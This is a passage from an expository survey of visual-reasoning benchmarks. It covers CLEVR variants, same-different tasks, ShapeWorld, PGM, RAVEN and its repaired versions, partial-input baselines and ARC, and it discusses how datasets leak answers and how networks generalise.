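A few extra training examples fixed most of these failures. Bahdanau and colleagues added 36 questions of each new type to the training data, 252 in all. When these questions came with programs, the neural-symbolic system reached 100% on every test. Without programs, it reached only 51.2% on the "and" questions because its trial-and-error search never found a correct program to reward. MAC improved on nearly every test, but on six of the seven it remained 5 to 20 points below its accuracy on similar CLEVR questions. The systems were close to the general rule in that they needed little more data to learn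 it, but they had not inferred it from the original 700,000 questions.

### Planted coincidences

CoGenT and CLOSURE test models on combinations left out of training. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) instead planted a false clue in CLEVR-Hans, a task of sorting CLEVR pictures into classes. In the smaller version, pictures in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is grey in all the training and validation pictures, but its colour is random in the test pictures. The second class has a small sphere and a small metal cube, and the sphere is always metal until the test. The third class, with a large blue sphere and a small yellow one, has no false clue.

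A standard CNN scored 99.6% on the validation pictures but 70.3% on the test pictures. A neural-symbolic model, which first lists each object's properties, fell from 98.6% to 81.7%. Listing the properties made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it.

The neural-symbolic model's error was easier to correct than the CNN's. Stammer and colleagues first trained the CNN to look at the relevant objects, which hardly changed its test score (70.8%). The grey and the cube are in the same place, so training a network where to look cannot teach it which property to use. The neural-symbolic model could be trained with rules about properties. Training it never to use grey raised its accuracy on the first class from 53% to 83.5%, and training it with the full class rules raised its overall score to 91.3%.

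The training pictures fit "large grey cube" as well as they fit "large cube", the same ambiguity as in Goodman's example of "green" and "grue", so these results do not prove that a CNN cannot learn "large cube".

### Same or different

In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018), later expanded as *Not-So-CLEVR*, Ricci, Kim and Serre doubted that CNNs could learn some relations at all. Whether two things are the same does not depend on what they look like, and Ricci told Quanta Magazine in 2021 that this is the simplest such question one can ask about an image.

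Researchers began by training nine CNNs on each of the 23 problems in the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, which ask whether a drawing of closed curves follows a rule. The networks did worse on rules about sameness than on rules about position. On the hardest problem, in which one shape is the mirror image of the other, the best network was close to chance after a million examples, while people had needed about six.

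Those problems differ in appearance as well as in rule, so Ricci and colleagues then built two tasks that use exactly the same pictures. Any difference in difficulty must therefore come from the rule. Each picture contains small square patterns of black and white dots on a blank background. In one task, the network has to say whether two patterns are identical. In the other, it has to say whether they lie side by side or one above the other.

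The networks learned the position rule almost immediately in every condition. They learned the sameness rule less well, and larger images made it harder to learn. When images were more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the training runs never rose above chance within 20 million images. Increasing the size of the patterns did not make the rule harder to learn, although it allowed many more possible patterns.

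Ricci and colleagues suggest that the networks learned filters that subtract one region of the picture from another, rather than memorising patterns. A network would need a different filter for each arrangement of the two patterns. A 4-by-4 pattern fits into a picture 30 dots wide in 729 places and into one 180 dots wide in 31,329, so as pictures get larger, the arrangements soon outnumber the filters a network can learn. This explanation fits the data well, but the researchers inferred it from learning curves and did not find the filters themselves.

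*SpatialSim* reports that relation networks also had trouble judging sameness in the longer study, despite scoring 97.1% on CLEVR's comparisons. They had less trouble when they received each shape separately, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in picking out the two objects before comparing them.

### Did only small networks fail?

All of these systems were small by later standards and learned from one dataset, so their failures might reflect those limitations rather than any limit of neural networks. This explanation is at least partly right for sameness. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) shows that networks of this kind can learn same-different relations, although *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes how other researchers had cited the early results as evidence that they cannot.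 The 2023 experiments fine-tuned a CNN and a vision transformer, a design based on attention, after both had been trained on other images. Both networks then judged sameness correctly for objects they had not seen, provided that the objects came from the same source as the training examples.

In 2022, Puebla and Bowers found that CNNs, including large ones, did well on pictures like their training pictures but much worse on same-different problems drawn in another style. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) recounts this result and reports success with meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks to learn new ones more easily. The usual way of training CNNs on a single task may therefore be the obstacle, since their design does not prevent them from learning the relation.

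CLEVR no longer separates strong systems from one another. *NeSyCoCo* (2024), another neural-symbolic system built for such tasks, scored 99.7% on it, and 100% on two extensions that test references to objects and abstract rules. It scored 95% on a third extension, made of multi-step puzzles, and people who checked the five errors attributed them to wrong labels in the data.

General vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of pictures and text, are harder to test in this way because CoGenT and CLOSURE depend on knowing what the training data left out. Data from the web almost certainly includes red cubes and phrases of every kind after "or", so neither test would contain anything new for a model trained on it. The data may also include CLEVR itself. The training and validation answers have been public for years, CLOSURE asks about CLEVR's validation pictures, and projects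 such as VICO turn edited CLEVR scenes into training data for general models. Such overlap, where training data includes test items or close variants of them, is called contamination. It makes a high CLEVR score from a general model weak evidence that the model can recombine what it has learned. A low score would be more informative, since familiarity with the test should only raise the score.

Rendering new scenes would remove the exact copies, but the combinations would still be familiar. An experimenter would have to create a new combination, for instance by defining an invented word in the question to mean "the same size but a different colour" and then using it after "or".

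## How ShapeWorld separates training worlds from test worlds

ShapeWorld (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2017) is a program that generates pictures and sentences to order. Users write one set of rules for the worlds a system trains on and another for the worlds in the test, so they can choose what to leave out of training. CLOSURE and the colour-swapping version of CLEVR, by contrast, each leave out one fixed set of combinations.

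### From a world to a sentence

ShapeWorld starts with a world model, a list of objects that each have a shape, colour, position, size and rotation. Eight shapes and seven colours allow 56 combinations. The program draws the objects as flat shapes in a 64 by 64 pixel image and adds an English caption. The system under test has to classify the caption as true or false, a task Kuhnle and Copestake call image caption agreement. Random guessing scores about 50%.

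The caption begins as a graph of its meaning, in which nouns stand for objects, adjectives for their properties and phrases such as "to the left of" for relations. The English Resource Grammar, a large set of hand-written rules for English, turns the graph into a sentence. CLEVR's templates contain ready-made wording, whereas adding a shape to ShapeWorld requires only one small piece of graph. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds*, Kuhnle (2020) reports producing simple captions in Chinese by switching to a Chinese grammar and translating the word list.

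One of Kuhnle's example worlds has five objects. Positions run from 0 at the left or top edge of the picture to 1 at the right or bottom edge.

| Object | Across | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow cross | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Red cross | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Yellow pentagon | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Red circle | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Yellow cross | 0.92 | 0.73 |

The program uses this list, not the picture, to work out whether a caption is true:

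- "There is a blue circle." The program picks out the circles and then looks for blue ones among them. The only circle is red, so the caption is false.
- "Most crosses are yellow." Two of the three crosses are yellow. Since 2/3 is more than 1/2, the caption is true.
- "A pentagon is above a cross." The pentagon is at 0.91, lower than all three crosses, so the caption is false.

In this world, the circle is 0.54 higher than the pentagon but 0.65 to the side, so the caption "A circle is above a pentagon" is neither clearly true nor clearly false. The circle is higher up, but in Kuhnle's rules one object is above another only if the vertical distance is greater than the horizontal one. The program discards such captions as ambiguous. The equivalent case would satisfy CLEVR's rule for "behind".

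The program usually makes a false caption by changing one detail of a true one, such as a colour, and checking that the result is false. The false captions are therefore about as plausible as the true ones.

### Different rules for training and test

In their paper on linguistic processing, Kuhnle and Copestake recommend making the training and test data differ, so that a system has to recombine what it has learned.

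In three of the four tasks in the 2017 experiments, the training pictures used 50 of the 56 combinations of shape and colour. Red squares, green triangles and blue circles appeared only in validation, and yellow rectangles, cyan ellipses and magenta crosses only in the test. Training still included other red shapes and other squares, so a system could learn "red" and "square" separately. Two tasks kept certain numbers of objects out of training. In one, systems trained on pictures with one, two, three or five shapes and were then given pictures with six.

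The table shows percent accuracy in training and then in the test. One system received only the caption, and another multiplied a summary of the picture by a summary of the caption. Two used co-attention, which applies attention to the caption as well as the picture. Most of the other systems Kuhnle and Copestake tried did no better than the caption-only one.

| Task | Example | Caption only | Multiplied summaries | Co-attention, parallel | Co-attention, alternating |
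|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shape | "There is a blue rectangle." | 51 → 50 | 81 → 66 | 90 → 78 | 92 → 77 |
| Several shapes | "There is a magenta semicircle." | 62 → 67 | 72 → 72 | 72 → 69 | 71 → 68 |
| Spatial relations | "A shape is below a cross." | 52 → 50 | 57 → 54 | 63 → 64 | 54 → 55 |
| Quantities | "Most shapes are rectangles." | 57 → 56 | 56 → 58 | 76 → 78 | 74 → 78 |

New combinations lowered accuracy most in the one-shape task. On true captions without general words such as "shape", the parallel co-attention system's accuracy fell from 98% in training to 73% in the test. Every system failed on spatial relations, even in training. A network trained only to name an object's shape and colour was right about 98% of the time, so recognising the objects was not the difficulty.

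Separate scores for each kind of caption showed that, on the spatial task, the system with multiplied summaries rejected most captions whether or not they were true. It correctly rejected 98% of the captions in which the program had swapped the direction, for instance "left" for "right", but it accepted only 41% of true captions in specific words and 4% of those in general words. The 98% score is therefore misleading as a measure of how well the system grasped direction.

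On the several-shapes task, the caption-only system scored 67% in the test, nearly as much as the systems that also received the picture. Many of the answers must therefore have been predictable from the wording, although Kuhnle and Copestake had described their data as free of hidden correlations. Such correlations are easier to find and fix when the data comes from a generator, but finding them still requires running a partial-input baseline.

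### What FiLM could and could not learn

FiLM, a network that adjusts its feature maps according to the question, had nearly solved CLEVR. In *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018) trained it on one kind of ShapeWorld caption at a time, with 500,000 items for each. The validation items followed the same rules as the training items. The test items added six shape-colour combinations and three object counts (5, 10 and 15) that did not appear in training.

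| Captions | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a red square." | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| "There is a cyan square or a circle is green." | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| "At least two shapes are green." | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| "More than half the pentagons are red." | 97.7 | 97.0 |
| Left, right, above and below, with only two objects | 85.1 | 61.3 |
| "A red cross is to the left of a yellow shape." | 50.6 | 51.0 |
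| "The left circle is blue." | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| "The lowermost yellow shape is a circle." | 50.8 | 50.2 |

FiLM handled new combinations of shape and colour almost perfectly but learned nothing about relations in pictures with many objects. This was surprising because CLEVR is full of spatial relations. Kuhnle and colleagues suspected that CLEVR's easier questions had helped FiLM learn the harder ones, and tested this by mixing the relational captions with easier two-object ones. Accuracy rose to about 95%, but it stayed at chance when the easy captions made up 45% or 60% of the mixture. Training on the easy captions first was more reliable. It also brought accuracy to about 95%, and it still worked when the researchers added negated relations, which had made the mixture fail.

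FiLM could learn spatial relations, but only with a suitable choice or order of training examples. Researchers could not have found this with CLEVR, because they all train on the same mixture. FiLM's accuracy also depended on small details of the pictures. On captions about numbers, it scored 99.6% when shapes did not overlap, but 55.2% when they could overlap by up to a quarter of their area.

In the thesis, Kuhnle retested FiLM alongside other systems, with shared settings and a newer version of ShapeWorld, and some of the earlier results reversed. FiLM scored about 97% on captions such as "The left circle is blue", but only about 74% on captions that join two statements with words like "or". Kuhnle attributes the changes to the different settings and data, and advises readers to compare scores only within one experiment. A single failure on ShapeWorld is therefore much weaker evidence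 about a network's design than about how that network performs with a particular configuration and training.

Comparisons within the experiment were more informative. On captions that relate two described objects in space, FiLM scored 77% and the relation network 74%, while the others did little better than a simple baseline. Both leading systems also received a map of each region's position in the picture. The relation network's score dropped sharply when Kuhnle removed this map, and a simpler network that handles regions one at a time did as well as the relation network when given the map. The relation network's distinctive feature is that it compares regions in pairs, but this apparently gave it no advantage on spatial captions. Comparing pairs may have helped on captions about whether two objects had the same shape or colour, where the relation network scored 91% and its main rivals between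 72% and 76%.

The thesis also found that holding out combinations created a shortcut. Red squares never appeared in the training pictures, but changing one detail of a true caption sometimes produced a caption containing "red square". Every such caption was false, and the caption-only network learned to reject them. On test captions that named a held-out combination, all the systems scored between 28% and 30%, far below chance. Kuhnle calls this overfitting, but the systems had also learned a rule that held throughout their training. A fairer test would keep those phrases out of the false training captions too. The earlier FiLM study, which reported 99.9% on simple captions, shows no sign of this problem.

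### How a network judges "most"

There are at least two ways to check a caption such as "More than half the shapes are red". One is to estimate how many shapes are red and how many are not, and compare the estimates:

$$|\text{red}| > |\text{not red}|.$$

One way to judge whether most of the shapes in a picture are red is to estimate the number of red shapes and the number of others, then compare the estimates. Another is to pair each red shape with one of another colour and see which kind is left over. Both methods give the same answer for every picture, but different pictures should be difficult for each. Estimates are harder to compare when the numbers are close, while pairing is harder when all the red shapes are on one side. In 2009, Paul Pietroski and colleagues used this difference to study people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and seemed to compare estimates.

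Kuhnle and Copestake (2018), in *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models*, repeated the experiment with FiLM, training it on ordinary ShapeWorld pictures and testing it on specially arranged ones. With shapes placed at random, the version trained on a wide range of quantity captions was right 100% of the time at a ratio of 1:2, 94% at 4:5 and 85% at 7:8. In half of the conditions, the more numerous kind was smaller, so that both kinds covered the same area on average. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so FiLM was not relying only on area, the wrong rule in the earlier example of circles and squares.

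People's ability to tell two numbers apart follows Weber's law, so it depends on the ratio between them. The Weber fraction is the ratio at which someone is right 75% of the time, and for adults it is often about 1.14, or 8:7. FiLM's was about 1.11 when the two kinds of object were mixed and 1.16 when they were on separate sides. The trend continued in pictures with up to 21 objects, although the training pictures had at most 15.

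Kuhnle and Copestake conclude that FiLM had developed something like people's approximate sense of number. Nearly equal numbers were rare in training, which could also explain the falling accuracy, but they argue that the fall would then have been more sudden. They also argue that it would have been steeper for the network that saw few captions about halves, which it wasn't. Both arguments are reasonable, but separating the two kinds lowered that network's accuracy at 7:8 from 85% to 72%, so arrangement mattered as well. Kuhnle and Copestake accept that behaviour alone probably cannot rule out pairing. FiLM's Weber fraction closely matched people's, but this may be a coincidence, since a different amount of training might have changed it.

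### The case against fixed datasets

In the thesis, Kuhnle argues that researchers use fixed datasets to test two kinds of ability, and that these datasets suit only one. A large sample of real recordings is a sensible test of a speech recogniser because nobody can write down the rules for recognising speech. The rules for counting are known. Someone testing whether a system can count would therefore make pictures with chosen numbers of objects, add distractions and look closely at the errors, rather than ask people to write questions about internet photographs and keep those beginning "How many".

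Kuhnle's alternative is modeled on unit testing, in which programmers check one small function at a time. Each test should target one ability and end in a clear pass or fail, and each result should suggest the next test. A gain of one or two points on a broad dataset is a much weaker guide. On the VQA dataset, for instance, systems with very different designs had improved by similar amounts, and the overall score could not show what each design was good at.

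Kuhnle's results were seldom a clear pass or fail. For example, it is hard to say whether a system that scores 77% on spatial relations has the ability. ShapeWorld also differed less from a fixed dataset in practice than in principle. Generating items took longer than training a network on them, so Kuhnle made each dataset once and reused it. Another researcher who doubts a result can still change one setting and run the test again.

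Far fewer researchers took up ShapeWorld than CLEVR, possibly because ShapeWorld has no single score to compete on. Kuhnle reports that most models that followed CLEVR were tested only on that dataset, and that researchers kept pursuing tiny gains after passing 95%. However, he also credits bAbI, a suite of separate reading tasks built from generated stories, with an impact similar to CLEVR's, so a benchmark can succeed without a single score.

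Comparability may matter more, because groups that report CLEVR scores have used the same questions, whereas FiLM's results on ShapeWorld changed with the version and settings. CLEVR also came out about four months earlier. Kuhnle and colleagues ran out of memory trying to run the system of predicted programs and modules on ShapeWorld. CLEVR's makers released the code as well as the dataset, so users could generate their own data and still compare scores on the shared questions.

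Several projects adopted ShapeWorld more for its pictures with matching descriptions than for its held-out combinations. Among those Kuhnle lists, Andreas and colleagues (2018) studied whether learning from descriptions first helps a network classify images, and Graesser and colleagues (2019) studied how artificial agents develop their own language when one has to tell another which object to pick.

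Xie, Kuhnle and others ran the grammar in reverse to check captions written by a network. Their program converts each caption into a graph and compares it with the world model. One network's captions were all true when they only had to mention an object in the picture, but only about 45–60% were true when they described spatial relations, numbers or proportions. BLEU and SPICE, two standard measures that compare a caption with reference captions, gave spatial captions almost the same scores as simple ones, although the share of true captions was about 40 percentage points lower for the spatial ones.

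## How answer choices gave away the solutions to matrix puzzles

Each wrong answer in RAVEN, a large set of matrix puzzles, is the right answer with a detail changed, much as ShapeWorld's program makes a false caption by changing one detail of a true one. This method does little harm when a system judges one caption at a time. But a matrix puzzle shows the right answer beside seven altered copies, and a system can pick out the original by comparing them. One network scored about 90% on RAVEN when it saw only the answer choices.

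### How PGM builds a puzzle

Generated matrix puzzles keep the format of Raven's test, usually with eight answer choices for the empty last cell. Suppose the first row has one, two and three squares, the second has two, three and four, and the third has three and four, then the empty cell. The missing picture has five squares. The squares may also vary in shade without following a rule, as a distraction.

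*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), the first of the two big sets of generated puzzles. Each rule in PGM combines a relation, a type of object and an attribute. For example, [progression, shape, colour] means that the shapes get steadily darker or lighter along the rows or columns. The relations are progression, three logical operations (AND, OR and XOR) and "consistent union", in which the three pictures in a row or column take their values from a common set, in any order. With XOR on position, the third picture has a shape wherever exactly one of the first two does.

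Only 29 triples are possible, because some combinations, such as a progression on the type of line, make no sense. The program picks one to four triples and chooses values that obey them. It holds the other attributes constant or varies them at random without creating an extra rule, then draws the puzzle. PGM has 1.2 million puzzles for training, 20,000 for validation and 200,000 for testing.

Random guessing scores 12.5%. A plain CNN scored 33.0%, a much deeper one 42.0%, and the best system, the Wild Relation Network (WReN), 62.6%. WReN puts each candidate answer in the empty cell, compares the nine pictures in pairs as a relation network does, and gives the candidate a score. On puzzles without distractions, it reached 78.3%. On puzzles with a single rule, it was right 80.1% of the time when the rule concerned number but only 26.4% when it concerned size. Some of its errors therefore probably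 came from misjudging sizes rather than from poor reasoning.

Barrett and colleagues also trained a network on the eight candidates alone. It scored 22.4%, so PGM's candidates gave away a little about the answer.

### Rules on unfamiliar values

PGM comes in eight versions, called regimes. In the neutral regime, training and test puzzles follow the same rules, and in the other seven, the test contains something held out of training. Colour and size each have ten ordered values. In the interpolation regime, training uses every second value and the test uses the values in between. In the extrapolation regime, training uses the lower half of the range and the test uses the upper half.

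The table compares WReN's accuracy on validation puzzles, which resemble the training puzzles, with its accuracy on the test puzzles. The last column gives the highest test score for each regime in three later studies: *Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024), *Funny-Valen-Tine* (Song and Yuan, 2024) and *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025). These scores come from several systems.

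| What is new in the test | WReN, validation | WReN, test | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral) | 63.0 | 62.6 | 99.1 |
| Values between those in training | 79.0 | 64.4 | 91.6 |
| Pairs of attributes | 46.7 | 27.2 | 96.9 |
| Pairs of triples | 63.9 | 41.9 | 97.7 |
| Single triples | 63.4 | 19.0 | 48.8 |
| Any rule on the type of line | 59.5 | 14.4 | 30.1 |
| Any rule on the colour of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 | 16.9 |
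| Values beyond those in training | 69.3 | 17.2 | 39.3 |

Extrapolation caused the largest drop, from 69.3% to 17.2%. The network that saw only the candidates scored 14.1% on the same test, so seeing the rest of the puzzle helped WReN little. Barrett and colleagues suggest that WReN may have failed to recognize values outside its training range, since the rules were the same as in the interpolation test. The Slot Abstractor, which later reached 39.3%, is designed to pass on how objects compare with one another but not what each looks like. This should help with unfamiliar shades, but its score is still far below the 91.5% it reached in the neutral regime.

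The neutral regime soon became easy for networks, and *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (2020) reports 98.0% accuracy on it. Networks later learned to handle new pairings of familiar rules, but their accuracy remains close to chance in the regime that tests rules on the colour of shapes. In that regime's training puzzles, the colour of shapes is always either constant or a distraction, so ignoring it causes no errors until the test. Barrett and colleagues point out that a person who can apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes.

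### RAVEN

In 2019, Chi Zhang and colleagues argued that PGM was huge but not varied, so a model might score high by closely fitting a few kinds of puzzle. Their dataset, RAVEN, has 70,000 puzzles in seven layouts, such as a single central object, separate left and right halves, or one shape inside another. An image grammar generates the layout, then the objects in each part and their attributes. The rules differ somewhat from PGM's. In one of them, arithmetic, the third picture is the sum or difference of the first two.

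Mitchell's 2021 review of abstraction and analogy describes the first results. WReN scored 15%, barely above guessing, and the best system scored 60%, while college students scored about 84%. Within months, a network called CoPINet reached about 91%, which seemed to put machines ahead of the students.

### Finding the answer by vote

RAVEN's generator made each of the seven wrong answers by changing one attribute of the right one. Here is a set of candidates for a puzzle that the reader cannot see:

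| Candidate | Shape | Shade | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | square | black | large |
| B | pentagon | white | large |
| C | pentagon | black | small |
| D | circle | black | large |
| E | pentagon | black | large |
| F | pentagon | grey | large |
| G | triangle | black | large |
| H | pentagon | black | medium |

Five of the eight answer choices are pentagons, six are black and six are large. The only large black pentagon is E, which is the right answer.

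The vote almost never fails. If *k* of the wrong answers change the shape, the right shape appears 8 − *k* times. Those *k* answers are identical in every other way, so each must have a different shape, or the generator would have produced the same picture twice. Every wrong value therefore appears exactly once, and the right value wins the vote unless all seven wrong answers change the same attribute.

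Sheng Hu and colleagues discovered this flaw and published it in 2021. As Mitchell recounts, they trained a ResNet, a standard image network, on only the eight answer choices, and it scored about 90%. The best system in the original RAVEN study scored 60%, even though it was also given the puzzles.

One likely reason a network could do better with less information is that some designs cannot identify which features are most common among the answer choices. WReN scores each candidate separately, so it cannot detect that most of them are black. CoPINet, however, is designed to compare the candidates with one another.

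The answers-only score proves only that the shortcut existed. To show that CoPINet used it, Hu and colleagues needed a version of RAVEN without the shortcut.

### Repairing the answers

Their version, I-RAVEN (short for Impartial-RAVEN), builds the candidates as a balanced tree. In the simplest case, the program starts with the large black pentagon and makes a copy with a different shape, say a square. It then copies both pictures and makes the copies white. Finally, it copies all four and makes those copies small. The result is every combination of pentagon or square, black or white, and large or small.

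Each value now appears four times, so every vote is a tie. For every candidate, three of the others differ from it in one attribute, three in two attributes and one in all three, so comparing the candidates doesn't reveal the original either. Hu and colleagues found that networks given only these candidates did about as well as random guessing.

CoPINet's accuracy with the puzzles fell from about 91% on RAVEN to 46.1% on I-RAVEN. This drop is good evidence that CoPINet had relied heavily on the candidates, because the new ones are not harder to tell apart. Someone who knew only that the answer is a pentagon would have five candidates left in the RAVEN example and four in the repaired one. WReN, which could not compare candidates, scored 23.8% on I-RAVEN, no worse than on RAVEN. Mitchell uses the case to argue that accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of performance.

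Benny, Pekar and Wolf released another corrected version, RAVEN-FAIR, in 2021. Their program adds wrong answers one at a time, each made by changing one attribute of a candidate picked at random from those already in the set. A wrong answer can therefore be a near-copy of another wrong answer. Near-copies are spread less evenly than in I-RAVEN, because candidates added early tend to have more of them than those added late. But the first wrong answer has on average as many as the right one, so the number of near-copies is a much weaker clue than it was in RAVEN.

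Newer networks soon did well on the repaired puzzles too. Hu and colleagues' own system scored 60.8% on I-RAVEN, and Małkiński and Mańdziuk list later systems whose makers reported scores between 95% and 98.5%. When Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained the same systems under one shared set-up, their own reached 95.9%, but some others did much worse. The one reported at 98.5% fell to 70.4%.

Even without the cue in the candidates, a network may not learn rules it can apply elsewhere. A-I-RAVEN, a variant by the same two researchers, keeps the repaired candidates but changes which attributes follow which rules between training and test. In one version, colour stays constant within each row during training and follows some other rule in the test. Their system scored 80.3% on that version and 59.4% on one that changed the rule for the type of shape in the same way. When they changed size and type together,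 no system scored above 33.5%.

### What a partial-input baseline can rule out

If a system scores well when given only part of each test item, the test leaks answers. A low score does not rule out a leak, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) explain in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They added one code word to each sentence in a set of sentence pairs. If the first sentence has A and the second has B, the second follows from the first. A with F means that the two contradict each other, and A with D means neither. A system that reads only one sentence of each pair learns nothing from its code word, but a system that reads both can get every item right without understanding English.

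A matrix puzzle could also give away its answer through the way its pictures are drawn. Suppose the drawing program shifted every picture slightly at random but gave the right answer the same shift as the picture beside the empty cell. Neither the candidates nor the grid alone would reveal the answer, but a network given both could pick the candidate with the matching shift without working out the rules.

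Feng and colleagues also found an unplanted cue of this kind in SNLI, a widely used dataset of sentence pairs. A model that read only the second sentence of each pair was right 70.1% of the time. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. For example, the noun "camera" helped the model classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, apparently because people in the training sentences smile at cameras.

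The result also depends on how the baseline is trained. Barrett and colleagues' answers-only network scored 22.4% on PGM, but 13.5% when they also trained it to name the rules of each puzzle. The answer choices were the same in both cases, so they still gave away information about the solution, but the second score alone would have suggested that they didn't.

Researchers often test large pretrained models by asking them to answer with part of the item missing, without first training them on such items. Brown and colleagues show that this can miss patterns a model could learn to exploit through training. On multiple-choice questions, their text-only model initially scored close to chance on both VSI-Bench (25.5%) and another visual benchmark, MMStar (24.2%). Training on part of each test raised its score to 39.1% on VSI-Bench but only to 29.5% on MMStar.

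Some benchmark audits now include answers-only tests. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) hides the picture and the question and asks models to pick the most plausible option. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, hides the question but keeps the picture and the options.

Repeating the test helps distinguish leaked answers from lucky guesses. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 visual tasks three times each without the images or videos. It passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts, so most of the passes were probably lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. Nobody trained the model on these tasks, so the result doesn't show whether a model could learn to exploit patterns in them.

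### Reasoning models

Language models can attempt I-RAVEN as text, with numbers in place of the shapes, sizes and colours. Much as with a CLEVR scene graph, errors in seeing the pictures then cannot lower the score. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.6% and DeepSeek's R1 scored 80.6%, without the thousands of training puzzles that earlier networks had needed.

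The same researchers then used a harder variant, I-RAVEN-X. Its rows can have ten pictures instead of three, and its attributes can take up to a thousand values. It can also simulate uncertain vision by adding irrelevant attributes and replacing single values with probabilities for several values. With all these changes, o3-mini fell to 17.0% and R1 to 23.2%, although o3-mini wrote 3.4 times as much reasoning as before.

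These figures combine several kinds of difficulty. In a later study of I-RAVEN-X, the same group found that reasoning models handled long rows and wide ranges better than ordinary language models did, but that uncertainty remained the main obstacle. Both models date from early 2025 and are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The neural-symbolic system ARLC did much better on the hard version, falling only from 98.6% to 88.0%. But its designers had built it to reason with probabilities about rules of this kind, which gave it an advantage much like the one Yi and colleagues' system got from hand-written operations on CLEVR.

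## How ARC makes every task new, and the theory of intelligence behind it

Every puzzle in PGM or RAVEN draws on the same short list of rules, so designers can study the list and build a system for it. François Chollet (2019) introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence* to prevent this kind of preparation. He wrote the tasks by hand and gave each its own rule, which should be new to both the system and the people who built it. The design follows from his theory that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and that skill at any one task is poor evidence of it.

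### From examples to answer

An ARC task shows the solver usually about three pairs of grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours, which the data files store as the digits 0 to 9. The solver then receives a test input, or occasionally two or three, and must produce the output for each. An answer counts only if the grid has the right size and every cell has the right colour.

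Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test input. The limit is now two, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, ARC Prize's guide to the current data. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, runs the benchmark and its competitions.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a very small task, shown here with a slash between the top and bottom rows and 0 as the background:

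| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

In each example, one input cell has a colour and the output is a grid filled with that colour, so the answer is 8 8 / 8 8. The solver can't copy it from the examples, which contain no 8 and no coloured cell in the bottom right corner. At least two other rules also fit the examples. "Fill the grid with the colour in the left column" would leave the test grid blank. "Add the four numbers and fill the grid with the total" gives the right answer, even though the digits are only labels for colours. A test input with two coloured cells would expose that rule as wrong, but this task doesn't have one.

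A task's examples never fully determine its rule. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) discusses a training task in which each row of a 3-by-3 grid has one grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row in the output. Another researcher's program for generating more examples of this task uses wider grids and divides each row into three regions. That version is consistent with the original examples, but *PotARCin* notes that a solver would have little reason to infer it. So the solver has to find the rule a person would naturally infer from the examples, not just any rule that fits them.

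ARC has no answer choices, so a solver can't use the shortcut that worked on RAVEN. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely, since even a 3-by-3 output has a billion possible colourings. Exact matching matters because some outputs differ from their inputs in only a few cells, so a system that returned the input unchanged would get most of the grid right. But a solver that has worked out the rule still fails if it gets one cell wrong, which is partly why Chollet allows several attempts.

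### Hand-made tasks and hidden sets

Chollet thinks an intelligence test is weaker if a program generates its puzzles. The generator is presumably a simple program, since someone had to write it, and a system that reverse-engineers it can solve every puzzle it produces. A generator also lets developers produce unlimited training data to raise a system's score.

Because ARC's tasks are made by hand, nobody can change one setting and run the test again, as Kuhnle could with ShapeWorld. The original set also has only 1,000 tasks, and Chollet warned that some might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. Other researchers have since written generators for the 400 public training tasks, so developers can now produce as many variants of those as they like.

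The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, to distinguish it from ARC-AGI-2, which followed in 2025. Both have four parts:

| Part | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | everyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | everyone |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | companies' models, during testing |
| Private | 100 | 120 | competition entries, run offline |

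The semi-private set exists because testing a company's model usually means sending the tasks to the company's own servers. ARC Prize requires these companies to agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. It also compares each system's public and semi-private scores. It accepts a new high score from an outside submission only if the two scores are within ten percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, or three on ARC-AGI-2.

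### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and their skill is evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill may instead come from rules that programmers wrote or from a vast number of practice games. Chollet argues that developers can give a program any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so a measure of intelligence must take both into account.

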